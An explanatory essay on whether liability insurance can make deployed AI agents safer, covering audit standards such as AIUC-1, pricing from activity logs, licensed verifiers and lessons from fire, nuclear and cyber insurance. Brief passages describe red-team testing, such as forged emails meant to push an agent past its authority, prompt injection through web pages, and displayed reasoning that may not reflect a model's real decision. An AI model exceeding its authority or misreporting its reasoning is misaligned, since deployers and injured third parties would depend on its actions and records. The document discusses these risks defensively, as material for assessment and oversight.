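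The framework's baseline is how careful a business would be without insurance. Suppose an agent would cause $50,000 of expected harm a year if its deployer took every precaution worth its cost. The deployer is overconfident and skips some, so expected harm is actually $80,000. Once insured, it takes even fewer precautions, and expected harm rises to $95,000. If the insurer's discounts and inspections then prevent $35,000 of harm, the total falls to $60,000, and insurance has made the agent safer than the $80,000 baseline. If they prevent only $10,000, the total is $85,000, which is worse than having no insurance.

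If the deployer had already been taking every worthwhile precaution, the insurer could not have improved on $50,000. Insurance can therefore help only if something has distorted the deployer's incentives. The best-known cause of this distortion is a shortage of assets. Others include overconfidence, a race against competitors, the hope of a government rescue, and safety research that rivals can copy for free.

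How much insurers do about such problems depends on several conditions. Trout expects them to try hardest when:

- the policy is large, since industry insiders report that limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention;
- the insurer specialises in one industry, or its policyholders own it;
- few insurers share the market, so competitors cannot easily take the benefit of its research;
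- the law is stable and assigns liability clearly and strictly, so that preventing harm pays better than arguing over blame;
- claims arrive soon after the mistakes that caused them.

AI agents meet few of these conditions today, although people often notice their mistakes quickly. Another advantage, which Trout describes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), is that an insurer can test a working AI system to its limits at little cost, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor.

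### What the framework implies for deployers

Trout applies the framework to developers of the most advanced models, and it gives less reason to expect insurers to regulate most deployers. Insurers make more effort with large commercial customers than with small ones. An insurer expects to pay out $1,900 a year on a booking agent, so an inspection that halved the risk would save it only $950, enough for a few hours of an engineer's time. Halving the risk of the medicine-ordering agent in the care-home example, which has $10 million of cover, would save $50,000.

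Insurance also adds less, as Trout's case for a narrow mandate assumed, when the risks are small and everyday or fall on a company's own customers. Applied to deployers, the framework gives roughly these results:

| Agent and harm | Incentives without insurance | Insurer's likely effort | Likely effect of insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up's assistant loses its users' bookings | Fairly good, because users leave | Small | Little change |
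| Start-up's agent orders the wrong medicines | Poor, because the start-up cannot pay | Depends on the size of the policy | Safer if the policy is large |
| Bank's agent makes small errors in customers' accounts | Good, because the bank can pay and wants to keep its customers | Considerable | Little left to improve |
| Large software company's agent shuts down strangers' networks | Poor, if the damage could exceed the company's assets | Large | Safer |

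Small deployers are an awkward case because they often have the worst incentives and get the least attention. Trout predicts that if a law required many developers and deployers to carry modest cover for all sorts of harm, insurers would compete for customers and mostly wait to learn about the risks from claims. This is another reason to limit a mandate to riskier agents, such as those that order medicines.

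Even a crude premium has some effect. If it depends only on how many orders an agent handles, the deployer has no reason to make each order safer but does have a reason to stop using the agent for orders that are hardly worth placing.

Insurers also gain from preventing harm only when it would lead to claims. When few victims recover damages, an insurer has as little reason as an uninsured deployer to pay for precautions. It may even save more by spending on lawyers than on safety, as Trout reports has sometimes happened in cyber insurance. Under negligence, a dominant insurer wants all its customers to meet the industry's usual standard, but it has reason to be wary of raising that standard, because doing so could make more of them liable.

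### What an insurer asks, tests and records

Insurers sell AI companies much of their coverage without examining the agent. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes ordinary policies for technology companies with an added clause about AI. Insurers set the premium from revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, as they would for payroll software. Testudo, a start-up that insures businesses against lawsuits over generative AI, told S&P Global Market Intelligence that it can quote a price within an hour based on the choice of model, the application and general facts about the business.

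AIUC takes a slower approach. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, an AI agent standard with more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and privacy. The maker of the medicine-ordering agent might go through the standard as follows.

First, the company and AIUC decide what to assess. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises companies with several agents to start with the riskiest, and says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board about banks' use of AI, recommends covering the whole system, including the model version, instructions, tools, passwords, spending limits and points where a person must approve an action. It argues that testing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular agent is under proper control. This supports assessing deployers separately from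 developers, since two agents built on one model may have very different permissions.

AIUC then looks for gaps and helps the company close them. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval to audit against the standard, an auditor has to review the agent's code, settings and logs. Testers also send the agent thousands of messages designed to make it misbehave. AIUC's submission gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The auditor would look for a list of permitted tools, limits on the size or number of transactions, and a record of each tool use. Testers would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. For the medicine agent, they might send a forged email from a doctor asking it to triple a dose.

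The logs are useful after an accident as well as before one. The standard, as listed on myctrl.tools, a website that catalogues such controls, calls for records of inputs, processing steps and outputs, and for rules on who can see them and how long to keep them. AIUC advises against relying on a model's displayed reasoning, because it may not match how the model reached its decision. A record that the agent read a certain email and ordered 300 tablets without human approval is better evidence.

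Turning the results into a price is harder. Trout reports that liability policies for technology companies typically cost 0.3% to 3% of the policy limit, which would be $30,000 to $300,000 for $10 million of cover. AIUC told Reinsurance News that the cost and availability of its insurance depend directly on the audit. But Insurance Thought Leadership points out that a score can change with the set of questions, the evaluator and the model version. Even if an agent passed 3,000 tests that closely resembled real orders, an insurer could be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 0.1% of the time. At that rate, an agent that handled 50,000 orders a year could still make about 50 mistakes.

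The assessment also goes out of date. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, reports that AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. In its submission, AIUC recommends a new assessment after a material change to any of the following:

- the model, its version or its safety settings;
- the agent's instructions, data, memory or tools;
- its permissions, spending limits or approval rules;
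- the number or type of customers, or the purpose of the agent;
- the threats it faces, including any serious incident or near miss.

These recommendations are for banks and may differ from the terms of AIUC's own policies. They would address the worry that a deployer can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon, but only if the insurer learns of the change. A developer's update would also count as a change, even if the deployer had done nothing. AIUC prefers to retest only what a change affects, which should keep the cost down.

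Shared software could reduce it further. ElevenLabs, which sells tools for building voice agents, says agents on its platform may already meet up to 75% of the standard's requirements, according to AiNews' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*. One agent that answers questions about property was reportedly certified in four weeks. If insurers could assess a platform once and then check only each deployer's own settings, they might give small deployers more attention than Trout's framework predicts.

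### Prices from activity records

An insurer could also watch what an agent does after the policy begins. Car insurers already offer discounts to drivers who let a device monitor their driving, and Trout cites an American study in which drivers who accepted became 30% safer. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI agents, using records of each message and tool use.

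One method prices individual tasks, because the same model can be harmless in a test system and ruinous in a bank. It sorts the agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing, moving money or deleting. It then scores each action for how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly an investigator could link a loss to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, and it is zero for an action that only reads information, so such an action adds nothing to the calculated risk.

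The scores produce an estimated probability of a claim, p. The insurer's expected payment is:

Expected payment = p × v × (1 − ρ) × average covered loss

Here v is a discount for weak evidence that the agent caused the loss, and ρ is the share of the loss that the customer keeps. The covered loss is the part above the deductible, up to the policy limit. With a 1% chance of a $200,000 loss, a $10,000 deductible, clear evidence (v = 1) and no further sharing (ρ = 0), the result is $1,900, the same as in the booking example. To set the premium, the insurer adds a margin and a charge for the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

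Insurers do not yet have a claims history to test this on, so Xu and colleagues used 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real records of coding agents. They assigned each task to a type of customer, such as a software company or a financial firm, and estimated the loss with fixed rules. They then compared prices based on the records with a single price for everyone using the same product. For the real records, they set the prices for each type of customer without using data from that type.

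| Tasks | Average error with a single price | Average error with activity records |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 simulated tasks | $17,700 | $569 |
| 709 real records assigned to software companies | $4,067 | $271 |
| 41 real records assigned to financial firms | $6,080 | $1,890 |

In the simulation, a single price made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial firms received a subsidy of up to $55,000. Adverse selection followed, as low-risk customers left and the price rose for those who remained.

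More accurate prices did not reduce losses, but using the record to interrupt tasks before dangerous actions did. The system interrupted a task whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of a review. Suppose a review costs $20 and has an even chance of catching a mistake. Reviewing an order with a 0.1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss is then worthwhile, because it prevents $25 of expected harm. On the real records, this approach cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers did equally well but reviewed 51.3% of tasks, compared with 18.8% under this approach.

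The study makes a good case for using activity records, but its dollar figures are not a guide to real premiums. The researchers assigned losses using their own rules, which use much of the same information as the prices, so part of the improvement probably comes from that overlap. Experts accepted 295 of 300 resulting labels without changes, which supports the rules but does not establish how much real accidents cost. When Xu and colleagues tested the risk score on 5,000 real coding records, it ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

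In simulations, accurate prices did not keep the insurer solvent. Premiums covered claims and costs in 4.5% of cases. Adding a heavy charge for extreme losses raised that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

The method also requires an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, because otherwise the insurer has no comparable records to learn from. A booking assistant would qualify, but an assistant like Andrew Bird's, with access to many of its owner's apps and accounts, probably would not. The deployer would also have to give the insurer detailed records, which for the medicine agent could include patients' prescriptions.

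### Insurers compared with licensed verifiers

A rival proposal has private verifiers, not insurers, judge AI systems. The government sets the required level of safety and licenses independent organisations to check that companies achieve it. Weil, who co-wrote the earlier paper on insuring emerging AI risks, describes several American versions in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal officials. Congress had not passed it by early December.

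California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have protected developers from tort claims if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. Connecticut enacted a milder scheme in the spring, which lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but would not protect it completely.

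Weil objects that the companies would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. If a verifier charged $10,000 to certify the medicine agent and overlooked that no pharmacist reviews unusual orders, it would keep its fee and its customer. An insurer that made the same mistake on a $10 million policy would expect to pay another $50,000 a year in claims. If the insurer were too strict and charged too much, it would lose the customer to a competitor.

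Supporters of verifiers reply that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that is too lenient. This could be a strong deterrent. If a licence is worth $5 million in future profits, and overlooking the missing pharmacist creates a 1% chance of losing it, the verifier also stands to lose $50,000 on average. Weil answers that the government would need enough expertise to recognise a bad assessment, and private verifiers were attractive because the government lacked that expertise. An insurer loses money after a bad assessment even if no official notices.

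Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products and other goods at the manufacturers' expense and has kept its good reputation. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the lab in its early decades, and that manufacturers still want rigorous tests because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. But much of the danger from advanced AI is to people who didn't buy it.

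Insurers do not answer to the public. A deployer that cannot get compulsory cover may have no more chance of a hearing or appeal than one that a developer has cut off. An insurer might turn away every agent that helps tenants fight evictions, because landlords often sue, even if such agents do far more good than harm. State officials supervise insurers, but mostly to ensure that they can pay claims and treat customers fairly. Weil considers this limited role an advantage, because the government would not need to know which AI systems are safe. But no official would be responsible for harms that rarely lead to claims.

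AIUC illustrates the problem. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells the insurance. No outside body accredits it. The deployer decides which agent to certify and chooses its own auditor, so the auditor, like Weil's verifiers, has an incentive to be lenient. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. How convincing this is depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself, and insurance start-ups often pass most of the risk to larger companies.

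Weil's proposal is for developers, but its main argument also applies to deployers, and in one respect applies better to them. Weil accepts that if a catastrophe would cost more than an insurer could pay, the insurer has little more at stake than a paid auditor. Most accidents involving a booking or medicine-ordering agent would be small enough for an insurer to pay in full. However, an insurer could closely study each of the few leading developers, but could not afford to do the same for thousands of start-ups deploying agents.

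Weil suggests that an insurer could pay an independent verifier to do the assessment, since the verifier would then work for someone who loses money when the assessment is wrong. Insurers that cover deployers could split the cost of having one firm test a popular platform. A law requiring insurance could also let the insurer choose the auditor, whereas AIUC-1 leaves that choice to the deployer.

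## What insurers have achieved in other industries

Insurers have inspected, tested and graded other people's property for more than two centuries, so the theory can be checked against a long record. But most of the evidence compares an industry before and after insurers became involved, and other people were usually trying to make it safer at the same time, so the insurers' effect is hard to isolate.

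### Fire, electricity and boilers

As Philadelphia grew tenfold in the 1700s, fire insurers encouraged owners to build in brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment, according to Trout. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that electric wiring later became a new cause of fires, and that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with it. Manufacturers could put the laboratory's mark on products that passed its tests. In 1896 fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model safety codes. A code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, but CSIS notes that states and cities almost always do, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set premiums accordingly.

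American cities no longer burn down as Chicago did in 1871. Insurers deserve some of the credit, but their share is hard to measure because cities also built water mains and hired professional firefighters, and there was no similar country without insurers for comparison. Switzerland offers a better comparison, because most cantons give one public insurer a monopoly on insuring buildings while the others leave it to competing companies. Trout cites Kirchgässner's research on Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopolists invest more in preventing losses. An insurer that covers a whole street gains much more from one fire-resistant roof than a competitor that covers a single house, because the roof also protects the neighbours.

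Boiler insurers made inspection their main product. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent inspectors to look for corrosion, cracks and faulty safety valves, and owners who ignored the inspectors could lose their cover. Inspection suited boilers because a trained inspector could see most of the important precautions, and the boiler would be much the same a year later.

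However, insurers did not cover every boiler owner or catch every defect. In 1905 a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The state introduced compulsory boiler rules two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model code in 1915. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, but in that period the law also required safer designs and many factories replaced steam engines with electric motors. Insurers had shown that regular inspection was practical before governments required it widely.

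In the 1910s, American states began to make employers pay for workplace injuries without proof of fault, and insurers sent engineers into factories to reduce claims. Trout reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. The Depression, the Second World War and newer machinery make it hard to say how much of the decline was due to insurers. But insurers had a clear incentive to prevent injuries, because they could not avoid a claim by arguing that the employer had been careful.

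### Crash ratings, anaesthetics and fuel tanks

Car insurers have had more success with manufacturers than with drivers. In 1959 they founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes ratings that buyers can compare. In 2009 it began rating roofs, giving its top rating only to those that could bear four times the car's weight, well above the federal minimum. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the institute's ratings prompted.

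The 90% fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century is weaker evidence. Trout says insurers contributed to it, but so did seat belts, safer roads, faster ambulances and drink-driving laws, and compulsory car insurance may have made some drivers less careful.

Deployers' insurers could use similar ratings to influence developers. Few deployers can compare the safety of models on their own, but a laboratory funded by many insurers could test all the leading models and publish the results. Developers would then have a reason to compete on their scores. The tests would need constant revision because a model may last only months, while a car design stays on sale for years.

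When premiums rose in the 1970s, malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential files on closed claims, looked for recurring mistakes and wrote guidance on avoiding them. Doctors who followed the guidance paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Monitoring equipment also improved in these years, so not all of the decline can be attributed to the project, though it gave hospitals good reasons to buy the equipment.

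Perhaps the most convincing evidence comes from petrol stations, whose underground tanks can leak into other people's drinking water. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) examined what happened when a state closed the public fund that had paid for clean-ups and left tank owners to buy private insurance, which, unlike the fund, was priced according to each owner's risk. Costly leaks fell by more than 20%. The victims were often strangers to the tank owner, as they would be for many AI agents. But the study compared private insurance with a public fund that ignored risk, rather than with no insurance, so it supports risk-based pricing more than it supports insurance itself. Risk is also easier to price for tanks because an insurer can easily find out how old a tank is.

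### Nuclear power and Three Mile Island

The Price-Anderson Act requires American nuclear operators to carry liability insurance, which they buy from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and charges more for those that score badly. Trout reports that the pool's scores broadly agree with those of the federal regulator and the industry's own inspectors.

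The insurers were also fairly good at judging the overall danger. A 1981 study of their premiums found that they expected about one serious accident per 400 years of running a reactor. A government report from the 1970s had estimated one per 20,000 years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is an accident every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. A 1992 review of the actual record found the insurers' estimate closer.

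None of this prevented the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The plant's operator already had liability insurance from the pool, so the accident is some evidence against the view that insurers make good regulators. Trout concedes that the sceptics have a point, but notes that nobody knows how many such accidents there would have been without the pool.

The type of insurance may explain part of the failure. Liability insurance pays for harm to outsiders, and little radiation escaped. The pool paid roughly $71 million, while cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion. Most of the loss was damage to the plant itself, which the liability insurers did not have to cover.

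The operators then created two organisations. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants, grades them and shares lessons from mistakes. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by its policyholders, covers damage to their own plants and related losses. An operator has to belong to the institute to buy a policy, and the institute's inspections affect the premium. Because the operators own the insurer together, each pays more if the others are careless. Another meltdown anywhere could also turn the public against all of them.

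This gave the institute real power. It once passed damaging information about a plant's owner to the federal regulator, and two of the owner's top executives lost their jobs. But concern for a shared reputation can encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing evidence began to emerge, other operators pressed the two sides to settle.

Serious incidents at American reactors have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, according to Trout. The federal regulator also tightened its rules after the accident and can close a plant, so the mutual and the institute did not achieve this alone. Trout offers them as a model for the few developers of the most advanced AI. That model would be difficult to copy among thousands of start-ups that deploy agents, because they have little in common and most could not judge one another's work.

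### How cyber insurance disappointed its supporters

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and other computer failures. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand it. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes the hope that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, give discounts to customers who adopted them, and update their advice every year, much faster than Congress could pass a law.

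The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to make computers more secure. They expect the same of AI insurance. They focus mainly on AI developers, but some of the harms they discuss, such as agents placing unwanted orders or transferring money incorrectly, are also problems for deployers.

Insurers lacked data on cyberattacks from the start. State laws, beginning with California's in 2002, made companies disclose thefts of personal information but not most other attacks, and many companies kept quiet about those to protect their reputations. Early policies covered little besides data breaches because those were the only incidents insurers could count. Even good records went out of date as attackers changed their methods.

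Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which might ask whether a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone). A company could truthfully answer yes and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that customers and brokers wanted the process to be quick, so an insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection risked losing the sale to a competitor that used only a questionnaire.

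Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Suppose a retailer with $20 million in revenue pays $30,000 a year for cover. If it spends $50,000 on better security, its premium stays at $30,000. It may suffer fewer attacks, but most of the savings go to the insurer.

A wave of ransomware attacks, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, and notes that cyber insurance has otherwise been profitable. In 2017, despite two of the most notorious attacks in history, American insurers paid out only about 32% of their cyber premiums. But the pandemic cannot explain the 2019 claims, and profits are weak evidence of better security, because an insurer can make money from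 careless customers if it charges them enough on average.

Lawyers made the shortage of information worse. After an attack, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. A finding that the company had ignored a known flaw could help people who sue it, so the lawyer may tell the investigators not to write it down or share it. The insurer may then have no record of which safeguards were in place, and sometimes even the company does not get the findings. This may save money in court, but it makes the next attack harder to prevent. Trout accepts that this happens and thinks only clearer liability and compulsory disclosure will stop it.

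Insurance can encourage attacks. Avraham and Porat, in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), point out that when insurers pay ransoms, the money helps criminals carry out more attacks, which makes more companies want insurance.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should make AI companies report incidents and test their systems instead of waiting for insurers to do so. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents only in 2022, ten years after the meeting in Washington. Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to require. But a regulator can compel companies to disclose their failures, while an insurer mostly learns what its own customers choose to reveal.

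### Whether cyber insurers now reduce losses

Trout reports that since the ransomware losses, cyber insurers have started scanning customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and getting information from cloud companies, and have largely agreed to require certain safeguards, including multi-factor authentication. In 2021, several large insurers formed a company, CyberAcuView, to pool their data.

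Applying for cyber insurance seems to lead companies to spend more on security. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 76% of companies had increased their security spending in order to apply for cover. The report, published by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, also acknowledges that insurers still have trouble distinguishing safe companies from unsafe ones. In another survey it cites, nearly a third of respondents did not know whether their policy included free help with managing risk. Only about 10% of small and medium-sized firms worldwide have cyber insurance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) found that most policies did more to encourage companies to manage the consequences of an attack than to prevent one.

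More spending does not necessarily mean fewer losses. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's news site, reported from a 2025 conference that 45% of new cyber claims in the first half of that year involved remote-access software without multi-factor authentication. Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk* describes research by Daniel Woods, who traced about 40% to 60% of the incidents he studied to stolen passwords and a failure to enforce multi-factor authentication. These figures suggest that insurers are asking for the right precaution, but that many insured companies still do not have it everywhere, years after insurers began asking.

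In August 2025 the broker Marsh McLennan matched thousands of organisations' answers about their security with their earlier or later claims, according to Secret Double Octopus' *No MFA, No Policy*. Such data can show which safeguards go with fewer claims, but not whether insurance made companies adopt them, because all the organisations were applying for insurance. A convincing test would compare similar companies with and without insurance requirements, as the fuel-tank study compared ways of paying for leaks. No such test seems to exist yet for cyber insurance.

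Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread multi-factor authentication much earlier and reduced the surge in ransomware, but competition for customers kept them from requiring it. They gained the power to require it once heavy losses had made cover expensive and scarce. If AI insurance follows the same pattern, insurers will be most lenient when businesses first start using agents.

### Directors' and employment cover

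Directors' liability insurance pays when shareholders sue the people who run a company. Baker and Griffith (2006), in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, found that insurers often did little that could limit misconduct, even though they had reason to look for signs of fraud they might have to pay for. One likely reason is that the executives an insurer would monitor also choose the insurer, and they can switch to another.

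*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) identifies seven ways liability insurers can influence behaviour, including pricing, contract terms, research and dealings with public regulators. These methods are not much use, however, if customers can avoid them by changing insurers.

Employers can buy insurance against claims such as discrimination and harassment. Talesh (2015), in *Legal Intermediaries*, found that insurers mostly taught employers how to avoid being sued, and gave less attention to making workplaces fairer. For example, an employer might learn to document a reason for every dismissal. That makes a lawsuit easier to defend against, but it doesn't stop a manager from dismissing someone for a discriminatory reason and recording a different one.

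An AI agent's insurer could give similar advice. It might tell the company with the medicine-ordering agent to lengthen its disclaimers, or to delete its logs as soon as the law allows. Deleting the logs would make it harder for an injured care-home resident to prove negligence, but it wouldn't reduce the agent's mistakes. Strict liability would make deletion less tempting, though missing logs could still make it hard to prove that the agent caused the injury.

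### Damage control or regulation

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that, as in these examples, most of what insurers do only partly offsets the moral hazard that insurance creates. A deductible, for instance, works because it leaves part of the loss uninsured. They argue that calling this regulation gives insurers credit for solving a problem they caused.

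Competition also discourages insurers from doing more to reduce their customers' risks. If an insurer spends $5,000 teaching a customer to run a safer agent, a rival that spent nothing can offer the now safer customer a lower premium the next year. Schwarcz later worked with Wolff to apply much of this reasoning to AI.

Trout agrees that insurance should be compared with a world without it, but replies that companies in that world are not always careful. Trout also argues that even a small deductible can change behaviour considerably, and that if insurance is compulsory, insurers need not worry that customers who have become safer will drop their cover.

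Abraham and Schwarcz agree that specialised insurers can reduce losses, and Trout finds that nearly all the best-known successes involved mutuals. They differ mainly over how often the conditions for success occur. On the record so far, the critics are right about cyber, directors' and employment insurance as insurers have usually sold them. The fuel tanks and crash ratings are good evidence for Trout, but they concern equipment that can be measured.

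### Where deployed agents fit

| Case | Frequency of claims | Can the insurer see the precautions? | Speed of change | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | High across many buildings | Yes | Slow | Policyholder and neighbours |
| Boilers | High in the 1800s, later low | Yes, by inspection | Slow | Owner, workers and bystanders |
| Cars | Very high | The car's design, yes; driving, only with a monitoring device | Years | Driver, passengers and strangers |
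| Nuclear plants | Very low | Yes, with specialist engineers | Decades | Operator, and the public in the worst cases |
| Cyber | Fairly high, though many incidents stay secret | Partly | Months | Policyholder and its customers |
| Directors | Low, but claims are large | Hardly | Slow | Shareholders |
| Employment | Fairly high | Hardly | Slow | Employees and applicants |
| Deployed agents | Few so far | Permissions and logs, if the deployer shares them | Months | Customers and third parties |

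The risk from deployed agents is most like cyber risk. Both depend on settings that an insurer's questionnaire can easily miss, and both change during the term of an annual policy. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, which would make it eight times as long after a year. By the time an insurer has collected a year of claims, its customers may be using agents for quite different work.

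However, agents have some advantages over computer networks. They are cheap to test, and many of their failures are ordinary mistakes, not attacks that adapt to each new defence. Trout and colleagues add that insurers can share error rates more safely than details of a hacked network, because error rates don't help criminals or expose personal data. They estimate that building an AI agent, using it and learning from the results takes about eight months, compared with ten years for cars and fifty for nuclear plants. If insurers pooled their claims data as the anaesthetists' insurers did, they might learn from mistakes much sooner.

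Insurers find it harder to learn from harm to third parties than from harm to their own policyholders. A company hit by ransomware knows at once and calls its insurer. A stranger who loses a place in a queue to a booking assistant may never find out, so the insurer gets no claim. Leaking fuel tanks also harmed third parties, but an inspector could find the leak and the law made the owner pay for the clean-up.

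How an agent is built may therefore matter more than the fact that it uses AI. The medicine-ordering agent does only one task, and a wrong dose injures someone whose family will probably complain. An insurer could inspect the agent much as Hartford's engineers inspected boilers, though it would have to do so more often. A general assistant is more like a large company's computer network, which insurers have spent over twenty years learning to assess.

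## Whether insurers will cover AI agents

An insurer can influence a deployer only if it is willing to sell the deployer a policy. A law requiring deployers to carry insurance would likewise work only if they could buy it. In late 2026, a few specialists sell insurance for AI agents, while many large insurers have obtained permission to exclude AI from businesses' existing policies.

### Berliner's nine criteria

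Insurers often judge a new kind of risk by nine criteria published in 1982 by Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. The Geneva Association (2025) applied them to generative AI, which includes the language models inside most agents. The third column below summarises the Association's findings, and the last applies the criteria to the care-home company's medicine-ordering agent.

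| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Generative AI in general | Medicine-ordering agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Hard to assess without systematic testing | Testers can try thousands of orders |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it could pay for | Faulty code could disrupt many services at once | $10 million for one deployer, far more if a shared model fails |
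| Average loss | A typical claim of manageable size | Potentially large | Courts have long experience of valuing injuries |
| Loss frequency | Enough incidents to estimate the odds | Little data now, probably enough in a few years | Few claims so far |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who cannot hide much | Insurers struggle to check how businesses manage the risk | Insurer can inspect permissions and logs |
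| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms | $50,000 to $100,000 a year before the insurer's costs |
| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | Some insurers offer $10 million or more |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content raises ethical problems | No obvious conflict |
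| Legal permissibility | Reasonably settled law | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing | Clearer for injuries than for financial losses |

Generative AI was rated worst on maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. (The association's own summary lists average loss, but one of the two summaries in the CSIS report on AI insurance lists loss frequency instead.) The association concedes that such ratings are subjective.

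Average loss looks like an obstacle to coverage partly because "generative AI" includes very different risks. CSIS lists losses from C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. An insurer does not need an average of the two, which would be useless, because a business that deploys a customer-service agent will not face a developer's copyright claims over training data.

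The association considers older AI systems relatively insurable because they do narrow, predictable jobs. For the same reason, the medicine-ordering agent should be easier to insure than a general assistant like Andrew Bird's.

Insurers could reduce the information asymmetry by asking better questions. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants. According to CSIS, the respondents relied mostly on opinion and collected little data on how customers used AI. Reconstructing an accident may be harder. Li warns that agents leave few records of their actions and do not always behave the same way twice.

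### A thousand policies that share one model

In the earlier booking example, each of 1,000 businesses has a 1% chance per year of an incident that costs the insurer $190,000. If the incidents are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and would see more than 20 less than once in 500 years. It could therefore cover its claims in almost any year with $3.8 million.

Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on one model, and that the 1% risk comes entirely from a flaw that would make every agent fail. In 99 years out of 100 nobody makes a claim, but in the other year all 1,000 businesses do, and the insurer owes $190 million. The average is still $1.9 million a year, but at $2,500 a policy the insurer would need 76 years of premiums to pay that one year's claims.

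These are correlated losses, which hit many policyholders at once because they share a cause. They make insurance more expensive even when the average loss stays the same, because the insurer has to keep enough money available for the bad year. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the cost per policy depends heavily on how many deployers share a model:

| | Independent incidents | Ten models, 100 deployers each | One model |
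|---|---|---|---|
| Average payments per year | $1.9 million | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
| Claims in a bad year | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Payments in a bad year | $3.8 million | $19 million | $190 million |
| Yearly cost of keeping that money available, per policy | $304 | $1,520 | $15,200 |

An insurer could try to cover customers who use different models, but only a few companies make the leading ones. The same attack, such as planting instructions in a web page, might also work on several models.

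Most real cases would fall between the extremes, because a flaw in a shared model does damage only where deployers have given their agents enough access. If 5% of the 1,000 agents had the permission that the flaw exploits, the insurer would owe $9.5 million rather than $190 million, so it has another reason to insist on tight permissions. It also has reason to want the developer to keep monitoring the model, since blocking an attack within a day could prevent most of the claims.

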